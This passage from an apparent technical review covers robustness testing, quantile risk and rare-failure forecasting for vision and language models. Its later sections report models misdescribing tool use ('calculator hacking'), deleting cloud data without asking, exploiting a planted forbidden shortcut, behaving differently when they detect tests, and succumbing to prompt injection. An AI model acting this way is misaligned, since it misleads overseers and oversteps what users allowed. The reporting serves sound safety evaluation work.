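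*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) comes closer to comparing measures. It tests segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel of an image. The networks, all trained on ordinary daytime street scenes, were tested on photographs taken at night and in real fog, rain and snow, and on 15 synthetic corruptions of medium strength. Across networks, the average score over the 15 corruptions correlated at 0.759 with the score in real conditions. The score on each network's worst corruption had a slightly higher correlation.

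That worst score is the lowest of 15 scores, each averaged over all images. It therefore cannot show whether a network fails on every image under one corruption or on different images under different corruptions. Per-image quantile accuracy would show this. Agnihotri and colleagues found the average and worst scores so closely related that they consider them interchangeable. They did not adjust for clean accuracy, and better networks tend to score higher under all conditions, so the correlation of 0.759 is not comparable with the much lower correlations of Taori and colleagues.

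For single corruptions, the correlation with performance under real conditions depended heavily on the perturbation distribution. It was 0.867 between synthetic and real snow, but only 0.349 between synthetic and real fog, and 0.270 between brightness changes and night scenes. Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did, with a correlation of 0.680. A corruption that looks like the expected weather may therefore not be the best predictor of performance in it.

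*CNS-Bench* (2025) found that the ranking of image classifiers can change as a shift gets stronger, which a single averaged score hides. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) warns that a model that leads at one shift strength can have a much poorer worst case. Both results are reasons to report scores separately for each strength, whichever measure the tester uses.

There is less evidence for vision-language models, which process images together with text. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) used a language model to choose realistic corruptions for six fields and found that robustness varied substantially among models. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) found that larger models are not necessarily more robust to visual corruptions. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (April 2026) stated that the robustness of these models to difficult natural images had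 not been rigorously evaluated, especially for tasks other than classification.

### Quantiles over whole domains

An intermediate measure such as the quantile can also be applied directly to natural shifts. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) treats each place or source of data as a domain. For a network that identifies animals, each wildlife camera is a domain. The paper assumes that the training domains and those met later come from the same distribution $\mathbb{Q}$.

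Let $R^e(h)$ be the average loss of network $h$ in domain $e$. Quantile risk minimisation looks for the network with the lowest loss level $u$ that holds in a new domain with probability at least $\alpha$:

$$\min_{h,\,u}\ u\quad\text{such that}\quad \Pr_{e\sim\mathbb{Q}}\big[R^e(h)\le u\big]\ge\alpha$$

The tolerance is $\rho=1-\alpha$, but it now applies to domains instead of perturbations of one image. At $\alpha=0.9$, the network may do badly at one camera in ten. At $\alpha=0.5$, the objective is performance on the median domain, and at $\alpha=1$ it is performance on the worst domain, ignoring domains of probability zero.

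The training algorithm computes the average loss in each training domain, fits a smooth curve to the distribution of these losses, and updates the network to lower the curve's $\alpha$-quantile. Smoothing extends the curve beyond the highest loss seen, which allows for new domains harder than any in training. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the quantile depends mainly on the spread of the losses, so the algorithm favours networks that do equally well in every domain, even if they do worse on average.

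The main natural test covered 182 animal species, with 243 cameras used for training and 48 others for testing. The table lists cross-entropy losses on the test cameras. Group DRO is an established method that trains for the worst domain.

| Training | Mean | Median | 90% quantile | 99% quantile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 4.99 | 5.25 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.29 | 5.54 |
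| Quantile, $\alpha=0.50$ | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.04 | 4.11 |
| Quantile, $\alpha=0.75$ | 1.05 | 0.68 | 2.35 | 4.88 | 5.45 |
| Quantile, $\alpha=0.90$ | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.11 | 4.48 |
| Quantile, $\alpha=0.99$ | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.44 | 3.55 |

An intermediate value, $\alpha=0.90$, gave the lowest mean, median and 90% quantile, although its mean and median were only negligibly lower than those for $\alpha=0.99$. $\alpha=0.99$ was clearly better on the hardest cameras. Group DRO, which protects a network against the worst training domain, did worse than ordinary training even on the worst test camera.

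These results support the intermediate objective, but they come from few domains. With 48 cameras, the 99% quantile depends on the two worst. Doing well at all 48 would show, with 95% confidence, only that a network does well at at least 94% of such cameras. Eastwood and colleagues add that the test cameras may be harder than the training cameras, in which case the two sets don't come from the same distribution. The losses also fall when a network becomes less overconfident, so a lower loss doesn't show how many more animals the network identified.

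A second test, on molecules, had 43,793 test domains but an average of 3.6 molecules in each. Ordinary training had the lowest mean loss, at 0.051, compared with 0.052 to 0.054 for quantile training. At $\alpha=0.99$, quantile training reduced the 99% quantile of the loss only from 0.49 to 0.46, but it cut the highest loss from 16.04 to 7.16. The highest loss is from one domain, which may contain very few molecules.

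An intermediate $\alpha$ offers little protection when a new domain reverses a pattern that all the training domains share. Coloured MNIST is an artificial test of this case. A digit's colour predicts its class correctly 80% or 90% of the time in the two training domains but only 10% of the time in the test domain, while its shape does so 75% of the time in all three. Ordinary training reached 27.9% accuracy, and quantile training reached 71.4% when it started from a network trained the ordinary way. The median objective, $\alpha=0.5$, did best on the worse of the two training domains, but only values close to 1 made the network ignore colour.

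Eastwood and colleagues also tested quantile training on five of the seven DomainBed datasets. It averaged 64.1% accuracy, against 63.3% for ordinary training and 64.6% for the best method in the comparison. Each of the five datasets has only four or six domains, too few to measure quantiles. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which introduced DomainBed, had found that careful ordinary training matched the specialised methods of the time. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that averaging over domains may have hidden real gains in the tail, and their camera results make this plausible.

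### Learned perturbation sets

Quantile training needs many domains. If they aren't available, a tester may still have pairs of images that show the same thing under different conditions. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, use such pairs to replace the usual ball of pixel changes. They train one network to encode the difference between the two images as a list of numbers $z$, and a second network, the generator $g$, to recreate the changed image from the original and $z$. The learned perturbation set contains everything the generator can produce from a $z$ of limited length:

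$$\mathcal{S}(x)=\{g(z,x):\ \|z\|\le\varepsilon\}$$

The model also learns a probability distribution over $z$. A tester can therefore draw natural-looking changes at random, search for the most damaging one with PGD, or in principle compute a quantile or tail average. Wong and Kolter measured only average and worst-case accuracy.

They learned one set from 12 synthetic corruptions of CIFAR-10 images, and another from real photographs of about a thousand scenes, each taken under 25 lighting conditions. The task for the photographs was to label the material at each pixel. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the worst case taken over the largest learned set in each experiment.

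| Training | Corruptions, average | Corruptions, worst case | Lighting, average | Lighting, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the variation | 67.0 | 10.1 | 37.2 | 14.9 |
| On the recorded changes | 87.7 | 17.8 | 45.2 | 27.1 |
| On random draws from the learned set | 90.5 | 43.4 | 41.5 | 24.7 |
| On attacks within the learned set | 90.3 | 55.6 | 41.7 | 35.4 |

For both kinds of variation, adversarial training gave much better worst-case accuracy than training on random draws from the same set, and almost the same average accuracy. With pixel changes, by contrast, adversarial training usually lowers average accuracy by several points. If the first result holds more widely, a compromise between average and worst-case training is less necessary when the perturbation set describes realistic changes.

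For real lighting, however, training directly on the photographs gave the best average accuracy, 3.5 points above training on attacks. The generator probably misses some of the variation in the photographs. It may also produce images that no real lighting could produce, because Wong and Kolter's theory ensures that the set contains approximations of the recorded changes but not that it contains only realistic ones. A worst-case search could select such an image, whereas a quantile would be unaffected by it if it were rare enough under the learned distribution. This is a practical argument for an intermediate measure, though nobody seems to have tested one on these sets.

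The lighting test used new scenes but the same kinds of lighting as in training. For CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter also tested three corruptions missing from the training data. Training on attacks within the learned set reached 89.9% accuracy on these, compared with 89.6% for random draws from the set, 85.0% for the recorded corruptions and 68.1% for standard training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a related method that trains networks against learned models of weather, lighting and camera defects. Unlike Wong and Kolter's method, it can learn these models from unpaired images, such as separate collections of sunny and snowy scenes.

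## Evidence from deployed systems

How often a deployed system fails depends on how common each input is and how likely the system is to fail on it. Engineers call the probability distribution of inputs in use the operational profile. Researchers have estimated how often rare failures occur in simulated cars and language models. In 2026, OpenAI compared the failure rates it had forecast for a new model with the rates it measured after release.

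### From a model's failures to a system's failures

For an operational profile $O$, the failure rate in use is

$$\lambda=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim O}\big[p(x)\big]$$

where $p(x)$ is the failure probability of input $x$. It includes every source of chance, such as sensor noise or a language model's random choice of words. Over $n$ uses, the expected number of failures is $n\lambda$.

The failure rate is an average, so it doesn't depend on whether failures are spread over all inputs or concentrated in a few. Rare conditions can dominate it. Suppose a car's camera takes 95% of its images in daylight, 4.9% in rain and 0.1% in snow at night, and the classifier misclassifies 0.01%, 0.1% and 20% of them, respectively. The failure rate is 0.034%, and snow at night causes 58% of the errors. If snow at night is three times as common as assumed, the failure rate more than doubles. The tester therefore needs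 accurate figures for conditions that ordinary test data rarely includes.

Safety is a property of the whole system, and Zhao describes how engineers could use a model's failure rate to make a claim about that system. They first choose a measure of reliability and an acceptable limit. The measure is failures per unit of time for software that runs continuously, such as flight control, and probability of failure per demand for systems that act only when triggered, such as a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown. Engineers then express the system's failure rate as a function of the model's. To do this, they decide which wrong answers count as system failures, match the test perturbations to the operational profile, and model backup sensors, conventional software and human supervision. Finally, they carry the statistical uncertainty of each estimate through the calculation.

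Zhao says that a rigorous method for all this is still an open problem and that engineers must build the model case by case. The operational profile is one weak point, as the snow example shows. Earlier reliability work that Zhao cites approximates the profile by dividing the input space into cells and estimating from data how often inputs fall into each. These frequencies are hardest to estimate for the rarest cells.

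Another weak point is the assumption that components fail independently. If a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in a thousand and fail independently, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters. But if a tenth of the camera's misses happen in weather that also blinds the radar, both miss the pedestrian about once in ten thousand encounters, a hundred times as often. Robustness tests of the camera's classifier alone cannot detect this correlation.

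### What scale does to the tolerance

A failure rate of one in a million produces about a thousand failures in a billion uses. The table shows how the number of failures and the failure rate a developer can accept depend on the number of uses, assuming the uses are independent.

| Uses | Expected failures at one in a million | Chance of at least one | Highest rate that keeps this chance at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
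| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | $5\times10^{-5}$ |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | $5\times10^{-8}$ |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | practically 100% | $5\times10^{-11}$ |

The expected number of failures is enough to base a decision on if each failure does little harm. If even one would be a disaster, doubling the number of uses halves the acceptable failure rate. Plain sampling cannot confirm the rate in the last row, because that would take about 58 billion test runs without a failure.

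A smaller tolerance moves a quantile or tail average towards the worst case, but very slowly in high dimensions. If the decision boundary is flat and the perturbations have only two adjustable parameters, a tolerance of one in a billion covers more than 99.999% of the distance to the worst perturbation. For random noise in a ball of 3,072 dimensions, even a tolerance of $5\times10^{-11}$ covers less than 12%. Heavy use therefore makes the worst case relevant for perturbations with few parameters, but hardly for independent pixel noise.

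A language model's output varies with both random sampling and the prompt. A billion answers to one prompt would probably include any answer with a probability well above one in a billion. But there are far more possible prompts than a model will ever receive, so a billion ordinary conversations provide little evidence about how it would respond to a strange prompt that only an attacker's search program would write.

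### Crashes in simulated traffic

Average drivers in the United States crash about 1.9 times per million miles. A plain simulation of a car that is equally safe would need about 53 million miles to record 100 crashes. Researchers shorten this with importance sampling, which draws dangerous situations more often than they occur and then corrects for having done so. If $R$ is the distribution that the tester samples from, then

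$$\lambda=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim R}\Big[\frac{O(x)}{R(x)}\,p(x)\Big]$$

Suppose failures occur once in 10,000 draws under $O$ and once in 10 under $R$. In the ideal case, each failure drawn from $R$ then has a weight of 1/1,000. With 500 draws from $R$, the tester sees about 50 failures and estimates the failure rate under $O$ with a relative standard error of 13%. If the tester instead took 500 draws from $O$, there would be a 95% chance of finding no failures.

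*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied an adaptive version of this method to a complete driving system, including its neural networks for perception. It estimated the probability of an accident on a simulated highway under a base distribution of normal traffic behaviour. The method was 2 to 20 times faster than plain sampling and 10 to 300 times faster per processor than driving on real roads, so most of the advantage over real roads comes from using simulation.

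Much larger speed-ups are possible if other vehicles learn when to create danger. Michigan Engineering (2023) describes how Shuo Feng and colleagues trained the neural networks that choose manoeuvres only on safety-critical moments. Training skips the uneventful miles that make up most driving, and the test car meets rare events sooner. The researchers put the speed-up at between 1,000 and 100,000 times, which at the upper end would reduce the 53 million miles to about 530. They also drove a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, using augmented reality to surround it with simulated vehicles.

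A speed-up over plain sampling lets the tester estimate the simulator's crash rate sooner. Neither the speed-up nor a track test with simulated surrounding traffic is evidence that this rate matches the one on public roads. If dangerous lane changes cause most crashes and the traffic model makes them half as common as they really are, the estimate will be roughly half the true rate, however many miles the tester simulates. Checking the estimate would require enough crash records from the same kind of car on the same kind of road to measure a rate of a few per million miles.

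### Rare outputs of language models

A language model's failure rate can be low because few prompts cause failures or because each prompt causes them only rarely. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied the first case in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimated the probability that a small model produces one particular token, or piece of a word, when given a prompt drawn from an artificial distribution, such as English text or hexadecimal strings. The model always picked its most likely next token, so each prompt either always produced the token or never did.

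One study scored several estimators with a loss that is lower for better estimates. For two of the models, guessing one constant probability had an average loss of 6.47 and 6.87. Two forms of importance sampling had average losses of 2.22 and 3.29 for the first model, and 3.23 and 3.16 for the second. The better form depended on the prompts as well as the model. On hexadecimal strings with the second model, the first form had a loss of 6.80 and the second had a loss of 1.99.

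*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling over prompts often finds no prompt that causes the rarest outputs, and so estimates their probability as zero. A developer who relies on that estimate will expect no failures even over a billion uses. Estimators based on a model's internal activations tend to overestimate the probability of rare events, because activations contain extreme outliers. The paper proposes a scoring rule for probabilities that span many orders of magnitude, and an estimator that multiplies the probabilities of successive levels, as multilevel splitting does.

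Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied the second case, in which the prompt is fixed and the answer varies. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests without trying to bypass their safety training. The table gives the percentage of requests that led to a harmful answer. To produce a greedy answer, a model always picks its most likely next token.

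| Model | Greedy answer | At least one of 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

The number of samples per request can change how models rank. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but with 1,000 samples per request it did so for more. A developer who expects to receive each request thousands of times could reasonably choose a different model from one who expects to receive it once.

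Another language model judged which answers were harmful, and its mistakes add up too. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 63% of requests. Olmo's result suggests that the judge's error rate was lower. If the rate was the same for all requests, it cannot have been much above two in 100,000, which is too low to explain the figures for the two Llama models.

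To avoid drawing 10,000 answers per request, Angell and colleagues sampled from a deliberately unsafe version of each model. They made this version by computing the average difference between the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples and adding it to the activations while the model wrote. They also mixed in the original model's word probabilities, or switched back to the original after the first few tokens, to limit the variation in the factors that correct for sampling from the unsafe version. The estimates mostly agreed with those from plain sampling and needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. This method requires access to the model's weights.

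A language model then reworded 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. The rewording changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the most harmful rewording raised the estimate from $5\times10^{-12}$ to 0.0015. The lower figure is far too small to check with 10,000 plain draws, and importance sampling can underestimate badly if the unsafe version of the model rarely produces the kind of harmful answer that the original model would give. Estimates near one in 10,000 are better supported.

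### Forecasting from a small sample of prompts

In deployment, both the prompts and the answers vary. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that a random answer to it shows some unwanted behaviour. This is the failure probability $p(x)$, with a random answer in place of a random perturbation. The share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold $\tau$ is therefore one minus the quantile accuracy at tolerance $\tau$.

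Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for large $n$

$$-\log Q(n)\approx C\,n^{-\gamma}$$

for constants $C$ and $\gamma$, provided that the tail has a common shape called Gumbel. Jones and colleagues fitted the two constants to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a test sample and then extended the curve.

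For example, suppose one prompt in 100 exceeds $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 exceeds $10^{-5}$. The exponent shrinks by a sixth, from 6 to 5. Each further tenfold increase in $n$ shrinks it by a sixth of its current value, to 4.17 and then 3.47. The forecast is therefore that one prompt in 100,000 will exceed $10^{-3.47}$, or about 0.03%.

The main experiment covered requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each, and the researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast results for up to 90,000 others. For most tests they computed the probability of one fixed harmful text or keyword, which takes a single run of the model. They compared the Gumbel method with fitting a log-normal curve to the whole sample. The errors in the table are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

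| Quantity forecast | Gumbel method | Log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in the deployment | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of their forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve, so it erred on the cautious side more often.

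If prompts arrive independently from a fixed distribution, the third quantity, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ uses, is $1-(1-\lambda)^n$, which depends only on the average $\lambda$. But a small test may not measure that average accurately. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 fails half the time and the others never fail. A million uses will produce about five failures, yet a test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of containing none of the dangerous ones. Forecasting the tail is then a way to estimate the average, provided that the sample contains some information about the tail's shape, which it would not in this extreme case.

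A smaller experiment used whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but many of these probabilities were already high, which limits how large the error can be.

Jones and colleagues simulated all the deployments in their study, which were at most about a thousand times as large as the test and drew their prompts from the same source. They expect the method to extend to billions of prompts, but the assumption most likely to fail in practice is that the source stays the same. Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast for new prompts and found it reliable, but their "deployment" was only 2.3 times as large as the test sample. It also consisted largely of new wordings of requests already in the test, because they split the reworded requests at random.

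### Forecasts compared with real use

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI compared forecasts of a new model's failure rate with real traffic. They took recent conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying information, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. A grader model then counted replies in 20 categories, including sexual content, harassment and lying about tool use. This method directly estimates the failure rate over the operational profile, using the earlier model's conversations in place of the new model's.

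The main test was on GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. The researchers registered their forecasts before the release. In April, before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates, they replaced them with forecasts from an improved procedure. Across this model and two earlier ones, forecasts and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

The simulation worked only about as well as assuming that each category would keep the previous model's rate. It was better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was more useful where behaviour changed, with the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

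The study also compared the simulation with a test of hard cases, a set of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. Across several releases, there were 13 changes of at least a factor of 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of them, and the hard cases 7. The simulation was also closer to GPT-5.4's actual rates in six of nine categories, but the researchers do not treat the GPT-5.4 result as confirmatory because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes. Still, the study is direct evidence that a representative average can predict changes in deployed behavior better than a harder test. It did not test an intermediate measure, such as a quantile or tail average over repeated answers to each prompt.

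The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator and behaves as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and the real environment, not to changes in what users asked. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 with a perfect copy of the environment.

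Simulation still can't reliably find rare failures. The researchers point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance that it does is about 10%.

Forecasts improve when the data match the operational profile more closely. The same study repeated the procedure with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within about a factor of 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely linked to agents. WildChat is mostly short chats, with few agent tasks.

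The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with two models, while another language model simulated the responses of outside tools. A monitor flagged severe misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 tasks (0.063%) for GPT-6 Astra and 73 (0.135%) for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference is unlikely to be chance, but at Astra's rate a million tasks would still produce about 630 severe flags. These rates are forecasts rather than measurements from actual use.

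OpenAI also gave both models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted a forbidden shortcut in the surrounding software. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. The hard test and the replayed tasks ranked the two models the same way, but neither model's rate on the hard test was close to the rate of severe flags in ordinary work. A developer who relied on Astra's zero rate would have missed the 34 flagged tasks.

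A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues asked a detector model to tell tests from real conversations. It classified as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and at least 98.9% of each set of conventional tests. In the later coding simulation, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Its rate of severe flags may therefore be somewhat too low. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than its predecessor.

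### When an opponent chooses the inputs

All these forecasts assume that inputs come from a distribution the tester can sample. An opponent instead looks for inputs that cause failures, so an input can matter even if its probability under the operational profile is one in a trillion.

Using past attacks to estimate a distribution does not solve this problem. Once the developer blocks the attacks that worked, opponents have a reason to look for different ones, so the defence changes the distribution. Opponents can also share what they find, so a prompt that took one person a million attempts to discover may work for others on their first attempt, and the failure rate can jump overnight without any change in the system. On this view, only a worst-case test over everything an opponent could do is relevant to security, and opponents can learn from a tolerance above zero how much of the input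 space remains open to attack.

No real attacker can search every possible change to an input. The usual adversarial test limits the change to each pixel, but someone trying to get past a spam filter or a face scanner has other limits, such as the number of attempts before the account is blocked. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that anyone who studies a set of attack rules for security purposes should give at least one convincing example of a real system and an attacker with a motive to follow those rules. The paper calls a rough analysis of this sort the bare minimum. Such an analysis can show that an attacker is weaker than the usual test assumes, but also that the attacker has options the test leaves out.

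Jones and colleagues modelled an opponent as a distribution of prompts, which they sampled from a language model told to elicit harmful instructions. They point out that searching for the worst prompt can find failures too rare to matter and miss others that do matter. But their simulated opponents do not learn from the tested model's answers, and the researchers acknowledge that real ones may.

If an attacker has a limited number of attempts, a worst-of-$k$ test describes the risk. OpenAI reports such a test for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document to try to take over an agent. The security company Gray Swan supplied 1,810 attacks. Within 15 attempts per scenario, at least one attack succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of cases for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

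The success rate beyond fifteen attempts depends on how the failures are distributed. If every attempt in every scenario had the same chance of success, that chance would be 0.6% for Astra, and an attacker with 1,000 attempts would succeed almost every time. If a few scenarios were easy to attack and the others impossible, the success rate would stay near 8.5%. Plotting the success rate against the number of attempts can distinguish these cases, but only up to the largest number tested.

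That curve still describes only the attacks in the test. OpenAI therefore also uses attackers that adapt to the model's answers and attackers that it kept out of training. This makes the test harder to pass by memorising known attacks, but it cannot cover an attack that nobody has thought of. Modelling an opponent as a distribution is a sound way to compare two systems against a stated attacker with a stated budget, but it gives no upper limit on what a more capable attacker could do.

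### Failures by chance and by attack

The table sorts the failures described above by who or what selected the input.

| Failure | Source of the input | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in simulated traffic | Traffic model | Chance |
| Calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 | Ordinary users | Chance |
| Severe flags in replayed coding tasks | OpenAI staff at work | Chance |
| Harmful answers after up to 10,000 draws | Researchers in the role of an opponent | Both |
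| Instructions for dangerous substances | Automated attacker that does not adapt | Both |
| Prompt injection | Attacks written to succeed | Opponent |

"Chance" here means that nobody was trying to cause the failure, and such failures need not resemble random noise. OpenAI attributes the flagged behaviour in coding tasks mostly to the model's eagerness to finish the job and its loose reading of instructions, so the failures probably cluster in particular kinds of task.

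In the cases marked "both", an attacker chooses the request, but the random sampling of the model's words determines whether it complies. Repeating the request is therefore a form of attack that requires no skill.

Calculator hacking is the only entry in this table that was measured in real use. The categories of harmful content that Williams and colleagues measured in real use are harder to sort, because a request for violent text may come from a novelist or from somebody testing the model's limits, and the published rates don't separate the two. The data also exclude business customers and programmers who use OpenAI's API, where the mix of ordinary users and attackers may differ.
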